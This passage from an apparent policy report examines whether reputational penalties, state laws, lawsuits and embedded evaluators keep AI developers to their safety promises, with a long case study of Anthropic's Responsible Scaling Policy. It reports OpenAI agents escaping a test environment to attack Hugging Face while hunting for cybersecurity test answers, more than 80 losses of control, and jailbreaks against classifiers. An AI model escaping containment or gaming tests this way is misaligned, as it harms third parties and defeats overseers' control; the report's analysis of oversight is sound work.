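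One investor's terms rewarded OpenAI for giving up a commitment. OpenAI had originally capped investors' profits so that any profit above the cap would go to its non-profit parent. In March 2025, the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure its business by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October and removed the caps, although the non-profit kept formal control. By May 2026 the company was worth $852 billion, according to ABC7 News.

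The two sides disputed whether the non-profit got a fair deal. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said the non-profit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it received in return. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the non-profit's stake was worth about $200 billion, The Mendocino Voice reported. OpenAI could have lost $20 billion in funding if it had kept its old structure.

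### Prospectuses and shareholder votes

Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about the risks. Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026, lists human extinction among them. Microsoft has warned in its annual reports since 2018 that if its AI products prove controversial, "we may experience brand or reputational harm". These warnings mainly describe harm caused by what the technology does, rather than by companies breaking promises.

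Warning investors in advance can also make a promise easier to keep. OpenAI once told investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because its duty to its mission came before profit. An investor who had read that would have little reason to complain if the company delayed a product for safety reasons. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring made such a warning much less convincing.

Shareholders of public companies can also ask for a vote at the annual meeting. The investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta to report on the risk that generative AI would spread false information. The proposal won about 21% of votes at Microsoft in December 2023 and roughly 17% at both Alphabet and Meta in 2024. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of Meta's votes. If he voted against the proposal and everyone else took part, it won about 44% of the votes he didn't control. Many outside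 investors evidently wanted more information, but founders with special voting shares could ignore them.

The investors behind these proposals asked the companies to report on a risk, not to restore a safety promise. Supporters may have wanted only to avoid losing money.

Share prices could in principle reveal a penalty, since investors react to news within hours. No published study seems to have isolated their reaction to a broken AI safety promise, and one of the best-known retreats shows why isolating it is difficult. On 4 February 2025, Google added the clause that made its safety framework depend partly on its competitors and dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Its parent company, Alphabet, published quarterly results the same day. Alphabet's shares fell by about 7% the next day, but analysts blamed weak cloud revenue and heavy spending plans. Even a penalty of several billion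 dollars would have been undetectable in a fall of that size.

### Which decisions changed

Google had made its weapons promise in response to employee protests. In 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out using its AI in weapons.

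When Google dropped its 2018 promise in 2025, employees could not get it to reverse the decision. The Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind staff in London sought to join a union and at least five people resigned. Staff knew they could lose their jobs for protesting, because Google had fired about 50 workers the year before in connection with protests over a contract with the Israeli government. The contract at stake in 2018 had also been small, and by 2025 Google's competitors were pursuing military work too.

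Staff have changed company decisions mostly when the company had little to lose or when investors wanted the same thing. OpenAI gave up almost nothing by releasing former employees from their exit agreements, and its investors wanted Altman back as much as its staff did. But it let researchers leave rather than give them the expensive computing power they wanted for safety work.

SoftBank's terms suggest that investors can change a developer's most important decisions, but they have used this power to loosen OpenAI's commitments. The shareholders who asked Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta for more caution have so far only complained.

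## A case study of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's RSP is a rare case in which people who designed a company's safety policy, worked under it or relied on it have argued in public about what its pause commitment did to the company. Their accounts can help show whether anyone inside feared the reaction to a broken promise beforehand, which can't be learned from sales, resignations and share prices because these show only how audiences reacted afterward.

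### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) modelled the first version of the policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter precautions than the one below. Anthropic's own models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to be able to protect it from criminal hackers. The company could release it only if experts had tried for dozens of hours to get seriously dangerous help from it and failed.

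The pause commitment followed from these rules. Anthropic would stop training or delay the release if it became able to build a more dangerous model before it had the matching safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic said it would not treat a catastrophic risk from its own models as acceptable just because other companies' models posed one too. The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only after consulting governments.

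The policy contained a firm promise, but it also set out how the company could change the policy. Changes needed the approval of Anthropic's board, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to oversee the company.

Anthropic drew attention to its pause commitment in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to a British government initiative, by calling the commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy the company was adopting unilaterally.

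### How the exceptions grew

The first big change came in October 2024, when version 2.0 of the policy replaced the rogue-state exception with a much broader escape clause about rivals. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, trace this change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

The clause appears in a footnote to version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would be adding little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act. From 2024 a careless competitor could release Anthropic from its promise, whereas in 2023 only something like a reckless rogue state could have done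 so.

Anthropic also made smaller changes to the policy. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. The new version extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, and later that month it put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect. It argued that the main danger was many people misusing a model, which was more likely to happen through jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) than through theft.

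Anthropic publicly logged all of these revisions. But compliance is less impressive when a company has relaxed the standard just before it has to meet it.

### Version 3.0 and its successors

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026. The table compares the first version, the last version before the rewrite, and version 3.0 (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
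|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Use temporary measures; if those fail, withdraw the model. Pause training of equally capable ones | No general duty to pause; delay in two situations that depend on rivals |
| If rivals are less careful | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must say so and lobby for regulation | Anthropic follows its own plan, and recommends stricter measures for the whole industry |
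| Safeguards for much more capable models | To be defined later | ASL-4, still mostly undefined | A "strong argument" that the risk is low, as an industry recommendation |
| Main public documents | Test results where possible | Summaries of tests and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals did. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards that it could lower if rivals were careless, but now it starts from weaker ones that it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

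The policy still requires a delay in two narrow situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The company will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one has good safeguards. A single competitor with such a model but without good safeguards could therefore remove the duty to delay.

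Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The reports also cover some models it uses only internally. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the risk anyway, its board and the trust must both approve. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

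The Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic says are not "hard commitments", but they can have deadlines. For example, Anthropic aimed to build an internal system by January 2027 that could match the outside researchers it pays to find jailbreaks. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October 2026. One of its next deadlines is 15 January 2027, for a policy framework on the pace of AI development (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). But Anthropic picks goals it thinks it can reach and decides for itself whether it has reached them.

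Four more versions followed by July. In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could pause even when the policy didn't require it, and version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances to make its models safer. This is a statement of attitude, so it would be hard to prove that Anthropic had broken it. In December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current.

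Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees who can check the company's claims against its full Risk Reports. In February, Anthropic had promised to show unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, still a large audience, and to give the rest lightly redacted copies, because the company is growing and some of the information is very sensitive.

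The reports are substantial. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has about 60 pages on the danger that its models might pursue their own goals, including a section on the limits of the company's argument.

### Why Anthropic says it changed the policy

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: its tests were often inconclusive about whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no single company could easily meet the strictest requirements. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting a model from the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, but said this would have defeated the purpose.

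Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He also denied that the company was making a U-turn.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a longer defence the same day and presented it as his personal view. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He argued mainly that the old policy was badly designed. Unlike the company, he put little weight on the political climate, which he thought had been unpromising for some time.

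Karnofsky had hoped that a company would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a public safety target, and he thinks this happened with Anthropic's defenses against jailbreaks. To block requests for help with weapons, Anthropic built classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Researchers prioritized them largely because of the RSP. Other teams then had to run the classifiers cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and decide whom to exempt. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have got so many busy departments to cooperate without something like the RSP, although he is unsure the result was worth the effort.

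At the next level of model capability, however, the policy seemed to require Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed hackers, and its leaders thought models could reach that level within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time without slowing down drastically or pausing, perhaps for years. If staff concluded that a model had reached that level, they would badly damage the company. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were still below the threshold or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result.

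Karnofsky also thinks it was a mistake to promise a pause regardless of what rivals did. Some competitors would treat a pause as a chance to catch up. A pause also might not persuade governments to act, because there may be a long period in which a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects that if it had stopped all development without such evidence, people would have called it alarmist. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause, but he doubts that anyone can specify them well in advance.

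He preferred to make the change before the promise became hard to keep. If Anthropic had waited until a model crossed the threshold and then used its escape clause, other developers might have learned that they could scrap any safety promise once it became inconvenient.

### What the critics say Anthropic owes

The best-known critics did not insist that Anthropic keep the promise regardless of circumstances. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), praised the company for admitting the change openly and in advance. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable". Both still thought that Anthropic had broken a promise and should be held to account for it. In their view, a company that breaks a promise for an excellent reason still owes something to the people who relied on that promise.

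Their main evidence is statements by Anthropic staff. In 2023 a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would actually pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the document. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He adds that some said Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers, the requirement Karnofsky later called unachievable. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy set clear conditions, not that those conditions would never change.

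Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argued that Anthropic had gained a lot from the impression that its commitments were firm. He said the company had used the policy to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and promote voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict laws.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, agreed that the early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more "ironclad" than they turned out to be, and said this showed poor judgement. He thought the RSP had played some role in recruitment, but a smaller one than earlier suggestions that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. These admissions are fairly good evidence that Anthropic received an announcement reward, since Thomas had no obvious reason to invent them, but nobody has estimated how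 large the reward was.

Karnofsky and Mowshowitz disagree most sharply about public anger at revisions. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, and worries that companies will hide their mistakes if every loosened rule looks dishonourable. Mowshowitz replies that the prospect of public anger was "exactly the enforcement mechanism". If people forgive every well-argued revision, a company can escape any promise it can make a good case for revising.

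Both are partly right. Some rules do turn out to be useless, but outsiders often cannot tell whether a company dropped a rule because it was useless or because it was burdensome. One compromise is to criticise a company less if it replaces the old rule with something equally demanding. The argument would then be about whether Risk Reports and a Roadmap are an adequate substitute for a promise to stop.

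The anger was also uneven. One commenter on Mowshowitz's article no longer took Anthropic's statements at face value, but was upset that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking safety promises than OpenAI for "laughing at the idea of safety". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. These remarks show how asymmetric audience costs can arise, since only people who had trusted Anthropic could feel betrayed by it.

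### The view from GovAI

Williams and Freund began with a negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options, and they preferred the third. It could keep the promise, pause when necessary and fall behind. It could keep the promise on paper and rely on the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and do something else to compensate.

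They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators. They doubt the reaction would be the same if Anthropic concluded in a Risk Report that the risk was unacceptably high and released the model anyway. They are less worried about this than some critics are, because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

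They also thought Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models. Competition may explain why Anthropic won't promise to stop for a year, but that doesn't explain why the company won't promise a board vote.

### What the fear of a penalty changed

Nearly all of this testimony comes from people with a stake in the argument. Karnofsky helped invent these policies, works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Habryka was recalling private conversations, and several critics had predicted that the promise would fail. Nobody can say how Anthropic would have behaved without the promise.

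Subject to that caution, the strongest evidence that a promise can constrain a company comes from Anthropic's safeguards against jailbreaks. Karnofsky recalls that when colleagues wanted to change how the classifiers worked, someone would often point out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next public report. This is close to direct evidence that people expected a reputational penalty and acted on that expectation. But much of the pressure was internal. Everyone knew the company's leaders supported the goal, and missing it could affect an employee's performance review.

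Anthropic also says it introduced the safeguards at "reasonable costs". A pause lasting years would have cost far more, and the company dropped its promise to pause before it had to keep it. This matches the prediction in the worked example earlier in the report that a developer keeps the promises that cost less than the penalty for breaking them.

Fear of a penalty may have slowed the retreat. Karnofsky began pushing for a new policy in February 2025 and needed a year to get it. Some of that year must have gone to drafting and internal approval, which any large rewrite would need. No model crossed a threshold that would have forced a pause during that year, so the delay doesn't show whether Anthropic would have kept its promise if that had meant pausing.

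Simple models of audience costs leave out the distorted judgements that Karnofsky worried about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would lose 100 by pausing and 150 by openly breaking its promise to pause. If those were its only options, it would pause. But suppose the tests are ambiguous and staff can declare the model safe enough, with a 20% chance that outsiders later prove them wrong and impose a penalty of 200. The expected loss from that is only 40, so the company will declare the model safe enough rather than pause or openly break its promise. Doubling the penalty for an open breach would not change this choice.

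Anthropic's record partly fits this account. In May 2025, when the required safeguards were manageable, it introduced them without being sure that it needed them. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold would not in itself have required a pause, because the main extra requirement was a written case that the company had controlled the risks. The episode therefore shows that Anthropic had considerable room for judgement, but it isn't evidence of misuse, and nobody has shown that Anthropic misclassified a model.

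A company can reduce this temptation by attaching fewer consequences to an honest answer, as Anthropic did when it removed the pause. But if nothing follows from an honest answer, the public may get a more accurate report about a model that the company releases anyway. A company can also let outsiders check its answers, which makes dishonesty riskier. Anthropic has run trial outside reviews, but its policy requires them only in narrow circumstances.

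Karnofsky also says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had expected people to treat later changes as dishonourable. This is direct evidence for the view that punishing broken promises leads companies to promise little, but it is one person's hindsight, and he now doubts the value of rigid commitments for other reasons too.

Finally, the expected reaction probably shaped the announcement. Anthropic released the new policy together with its first Risk Report and the Roadmap, so that it had something to offer in exchange for what it removed. It also acted before it had a model that required a decision. In Fearon's model, an actor who expects to back down does best to back down early, while the penalty is still small. Karnofsky's stated motive, to avoid setting a worse example later, would have led to the same timing, so we can't tell from the timing which motive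 mattered more.

According to Mowshowitz, mainstream newspapers still presented the change as a retreat from Anthropic's core safety promises. Staff had much more warning than the public. Thomas says employees could follow early discussion of the new approach from January 2025, and many had seen something close to the final draft for at least three months. Those who objected could have left before the announcement, so counting only later resignations would understate the penalty.

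### Whether rivals copied the retreat

According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its original policy within months. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed Anthropic's example, and fear that these companies will now use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything like Risk Reports. Karnofsky is less worried, because he does not believe that any leading developer would have paused for long on its own.

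Google and OpenAI may have copied Anthropic earlier. Anthropic added its broad escape clause about rivals in October 2024, and the other two added their own clauses about rivals the following year. But METR had recommended a clause of this kind in its original 2023 proposal, so all three companies could have taken the idea from there.

Much less is known about what rivals have done to their policies since February 2026. The Future of Life Institute found weakened pause pledges at other companies, but these are not clear evidence of copying, because OpenAI and Google had added their clauses before version 3.0. No published study seems to have compared each company's framework before and after version 3.0. Such a study would need to check whether a company dropped its promise to stop and whether it offered more openness in return. Even then, a rival might have made the same change because it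 faced the same competition and political climate.

The White House accord and the Paris Call, joint pledges that companies signed later in 2026, resemble version 3.0 in that their main promises concern auditors, internal controls and disclosure, not pausing when safeguards are missing. Governments helped shape both texts, which makes them weak evidence of what companies learned from Anthropic.

### A pause without a promise

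In November 2026, Anthropic activated part of its RSP shortly before its planned share sale, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. At the time, the Future of Life Institute was criticising the company for racing towards AI that can improve itself.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei argued that the size of the risk depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back.

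Nine months before the pause, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, so it is unlikely to have acted for fear of breaking that promise. It may have been worried about the models themselves, or about regulators, investors or critics. The pause is also narrower than the one it promised in 2023, which covered training as well as release.

The pause counts against the most cynical reading of version 3.0, that Anthropic would never again hold anything back. Mowshowitz had expected the company to go ahead with almost any release, and promised to publicly admit he was wrong if it paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. In early December, it was too soon to tell whether this pause would meet those conditions.

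## Laws, lawsuits and outside monitors as substitutes for reputation

A reputational penalty depends on how much people trusted a company beforehand and whether they hear about the breach. A fine need not depend on either, so in principle a court could penalize a trusted developer and a distrusted one equally for the same broken promise. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large AI developer for breaking its own safety policy, and New York will be able to from January 2027.

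### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the bill, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of this wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

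| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must publish a framework | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million the year before | The same |
| What it must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten topics, such as danger thresholds and outside testing | "In detail" how it "handles" the same ten topics |
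| If the developer changes it | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | The same |
| Maximum fine for breaking it | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for the fine | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |

Under both laws, each developer sets its own danger thresholds and decides what to do when a model crosses one. The state can enforce a pause commitment if a developer includes it in its framework, but neither law requires developers to include one.

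The laws also let a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason, but they penalize a developer that departs from its framework without saying so. This corrects one inequality in reputational penalties, which can fall harder on a candid company than on one that keeps quiet.

Both states softened their plans before settling on these terms. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), and a California State Assembly analysis shows that the maximum fine had been $10 million. New York cut its fines from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also dropped outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

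Officials will learn more from these laws than customers will. Californian developers must report serious incidents within 15 days and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the state's public records law doesn't cover the reports or the summaries.

### How far a fine evens out the penalties

A $1 million fine is tiny for the largest developers. OpenAI, with revenue of about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, took in that much every 26 minutes. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million would need more than 17 hours, so the same fine is 40 times as large relative to its revenue. The total could be larger if a court found many violations, but neither law explains how to count them when, for example, a model stays on sale for months without a promised safeguard.

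Even a flat fine could make developers' conduct more similar if it were large enough. In the earlier example, four invented developers have audience costs of 20, 35, 60 and 100, and each faces a safety measure equally likely to cost anything from 0 to 100. Suppose the law requires all four to promise the measure, and the state always fines those that break the promise.

| Audience cost | Keeps its promise with no fine | With a fine of 1 | With a fine of 40 |
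|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 21% | 60% |
| 35 | 35% | 36% | 75% |
| 60 | 60% | 61% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The fine of 40 halves the gap between the most and least reliable developers, while the fine of 1 hardly changes it. The larger fine works partly because developers can't avoid it by declining to promise, but under the real laws they can promise something easier.

A court ruling may also damage a company's reputation, and that damage could still be unequal. McDonnell and King found that among companies held liable for discrimination, prestigious ones were punished more heavily than others. If audiences treat AI developers the same way, an official finding of a breach could hurt a trusted developer most, even if every developer paid the same fine.

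In February 2026, the Midas Project made the first public allegation under SB 53, accusing OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI does not appear to have been fined over the allegation.

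OpenAI argued that the Midas Project had misread the framework, whose wording it called ambiguous. It said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. Ambiguous wording still helps the company, because a court would have to decide what the framework required before it could find a breach.

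### Safety claims as promises to consumers

State attorneys general have been more active under older laws against deceiving consumers. These laws can apply to a company's advertising and public statements, including those outside its safety framework.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The state accuses them of marketing ChatGPT, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). It seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Its claims include deception, negligence and public nuisance.

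Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was harming children, giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. No court appears to have decided whether the allegations in any of these suits are true.

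These cases treat a general assurance of safety as something a customer relied on when choosing a product. But they mostly concern harm to users. A customer would find it harder to show that they bought a subscription because of a promise about, for example, how a developer tests unreleased models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

California's suit, filed on 16 November, concerns the testing of unreleased models. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

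The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident.

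The two laws California relies on roughly match the two parts of a penalty. The claim under the state's unfair competition law, that OpenAI misled people, depends largely on what the company had said, so it resembles an inconsistency cost. The public nuisance claim is about the danger of the testing itself, so it resembles a policy cost. If OpenAI had said nothing about its test environments, it could still have faced the nuisance claim but would have been much less exposed to the deception claim.

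The possible penalty depends on how the court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of the unfair competition law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hypothetically, the total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 violations, but $5 billion if it found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each as a violation. This range shows why a company may fear a broad consumer law more than SB 53. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices.

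The investigation has already uncovered information that customers and staff could not have forced OpenAI to disclose. Xinhua reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. California says the company still refuses to give details of all of them.

Legal penalties can be unequal too, because officials choose whom to sue. Anthropic's models also hacked other companies, yet California has sued only OpenAI. The seriousness of the Hugging Face attack may explain the difference, and Anthropic may still be sued. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at both companies (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

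There is no public evidence that OpenAI lost customers because of the break-in, though no published figures seem to isolate its effect on subscriptions or business contracts. A large effect would be surprising, because OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data or interrupt its services. The direct victims were Hugging Face and the owners of five datasets that the agents accessed. ChatGPT users had little personal reason to leave, and lawsuits are most useful as a substitute for lost business in such cases.

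A fair test would compare the change in OpenAI's cancellations after 21 July, when it announced the incident, with the change at rival companies over the same days. Sensor Tower's figures allowed a similar comparison after the Pentagon deal in February.

### Monitors inside the companies

Fines and reputational penalties both require someone to notice a breach. In late 2026, the leading American developers agreed to three kinds of outside monitoring. Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI described its in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

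| | Access | Who publishes the findings | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff have access similar to an employee's | METR, and Anthropic cannot veto its reports | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI | Each assessor, independently | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
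| Auditors under the White House accord | To be settled; six companies must hire one by 31 December 2026 | The announced deadlines do not include publication | To be settled |

METR's position at Anthropic looks the strongest, because its staff can follow a problem into parts of the company that nobody had planned to examine, while an assessor with an agreed scope may never see a breach outside it. But OpenAI has four assessors with different specialities, and Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish than it gives METR.

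Redaction matters most when the confidential detail is the evidence of a broken promise. Suppose a developer promised to run 40 tests and ran 25. If it can redact the numbers, the public might read only that testing was "less extensive than planned". Miles Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, suggests that a neutral auditor could check whether a claim is true without publishing all the evidence. The auditor could then report that the developer broke its promise without describing the tests.

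A monitor can also clear a company of breaking a promise. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had properly tested its Deep Think mode, Google said it had, but outsiders could not check. An auditor with access to the records could have settled the question.

But monitoring only some companies can make penalties less equal. If two developers would each lose 100 units when caught breaking a promise, and outsiders catch one 80% of the time and the other 20%, their expected penalties are 80 and 20. A developer that lets monitors in therefore raises its own expected penalty. The White House accord reduces this problem by requiring an auditor at each of the six companies that signed it, but it doesn't cover developers such as Mistral and DeepSeek.

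Monitors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, who says it was over communications with METR. SB 53 forbids large and small frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation of the law to state or federal authorities, or to certain people within the company. It doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists among those recipients. An employee who believes the company has broken its framework is therefore safer telling the attorney general than telling METR.

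### How liability affects the wording of promises

If a state can fine a company for breaking its framework, the company's lawyers have a reason to remove any commitment it might fail to keep. xAI's framework set a numerical limit on how often a model could lie in a particular test, and outsiders could see when a model exceeded it. A promise only to "consider honesty when making release decisions" would be almost impossible to break. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it.

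Some companies kept quiet about their climate targets for fear of a penalty. The laws bar a large AI developer from keeping its whole framework private, but it can still make the framework vague. An earlier version of SB 53 required companies to describe their safety procedures "in specific detail", according to CalMatters, but the final law doesn't. New York kept the words "in detail", and its Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act, so it may be able to demand more precise frameworks.

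Anthropic separated its ambitious promises from its legal ones in another way, by writing a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeping its RSP as a voluntary policy that can go further than the law. Anthropic said the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning such commitments later. It had supported the bill partly because developers would face "monetary penalties" for breaking the commitments in their frameworks.

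Two months after SB 53 came into force, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment from its RSP. SB 53 would have allowed this even if the RSP had been the company's legal framework, because Anthropic published the new version with its reasons. Since the compliance framework is a separate document, the state enforces that framework, while the RSP is enforced mainly by reputation. But SB 53 also limits what Anthropic can say about the RSP, because it prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

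A company may have good reasons to keep two documents, since it might publish no aspirations at all if each one could lead to a fine. This evidence also comes from one company, and no published study seems to have compared frameworks from before and after SB 53 to see whether they became vaguer.

### The legal risk of slowing down together

Developers that are unwilling to pause alone may want to pause together. But US antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because such agreements leave customers with fewer or worse products. The law allows each company to decide independently to slow down, even if the others do the same.

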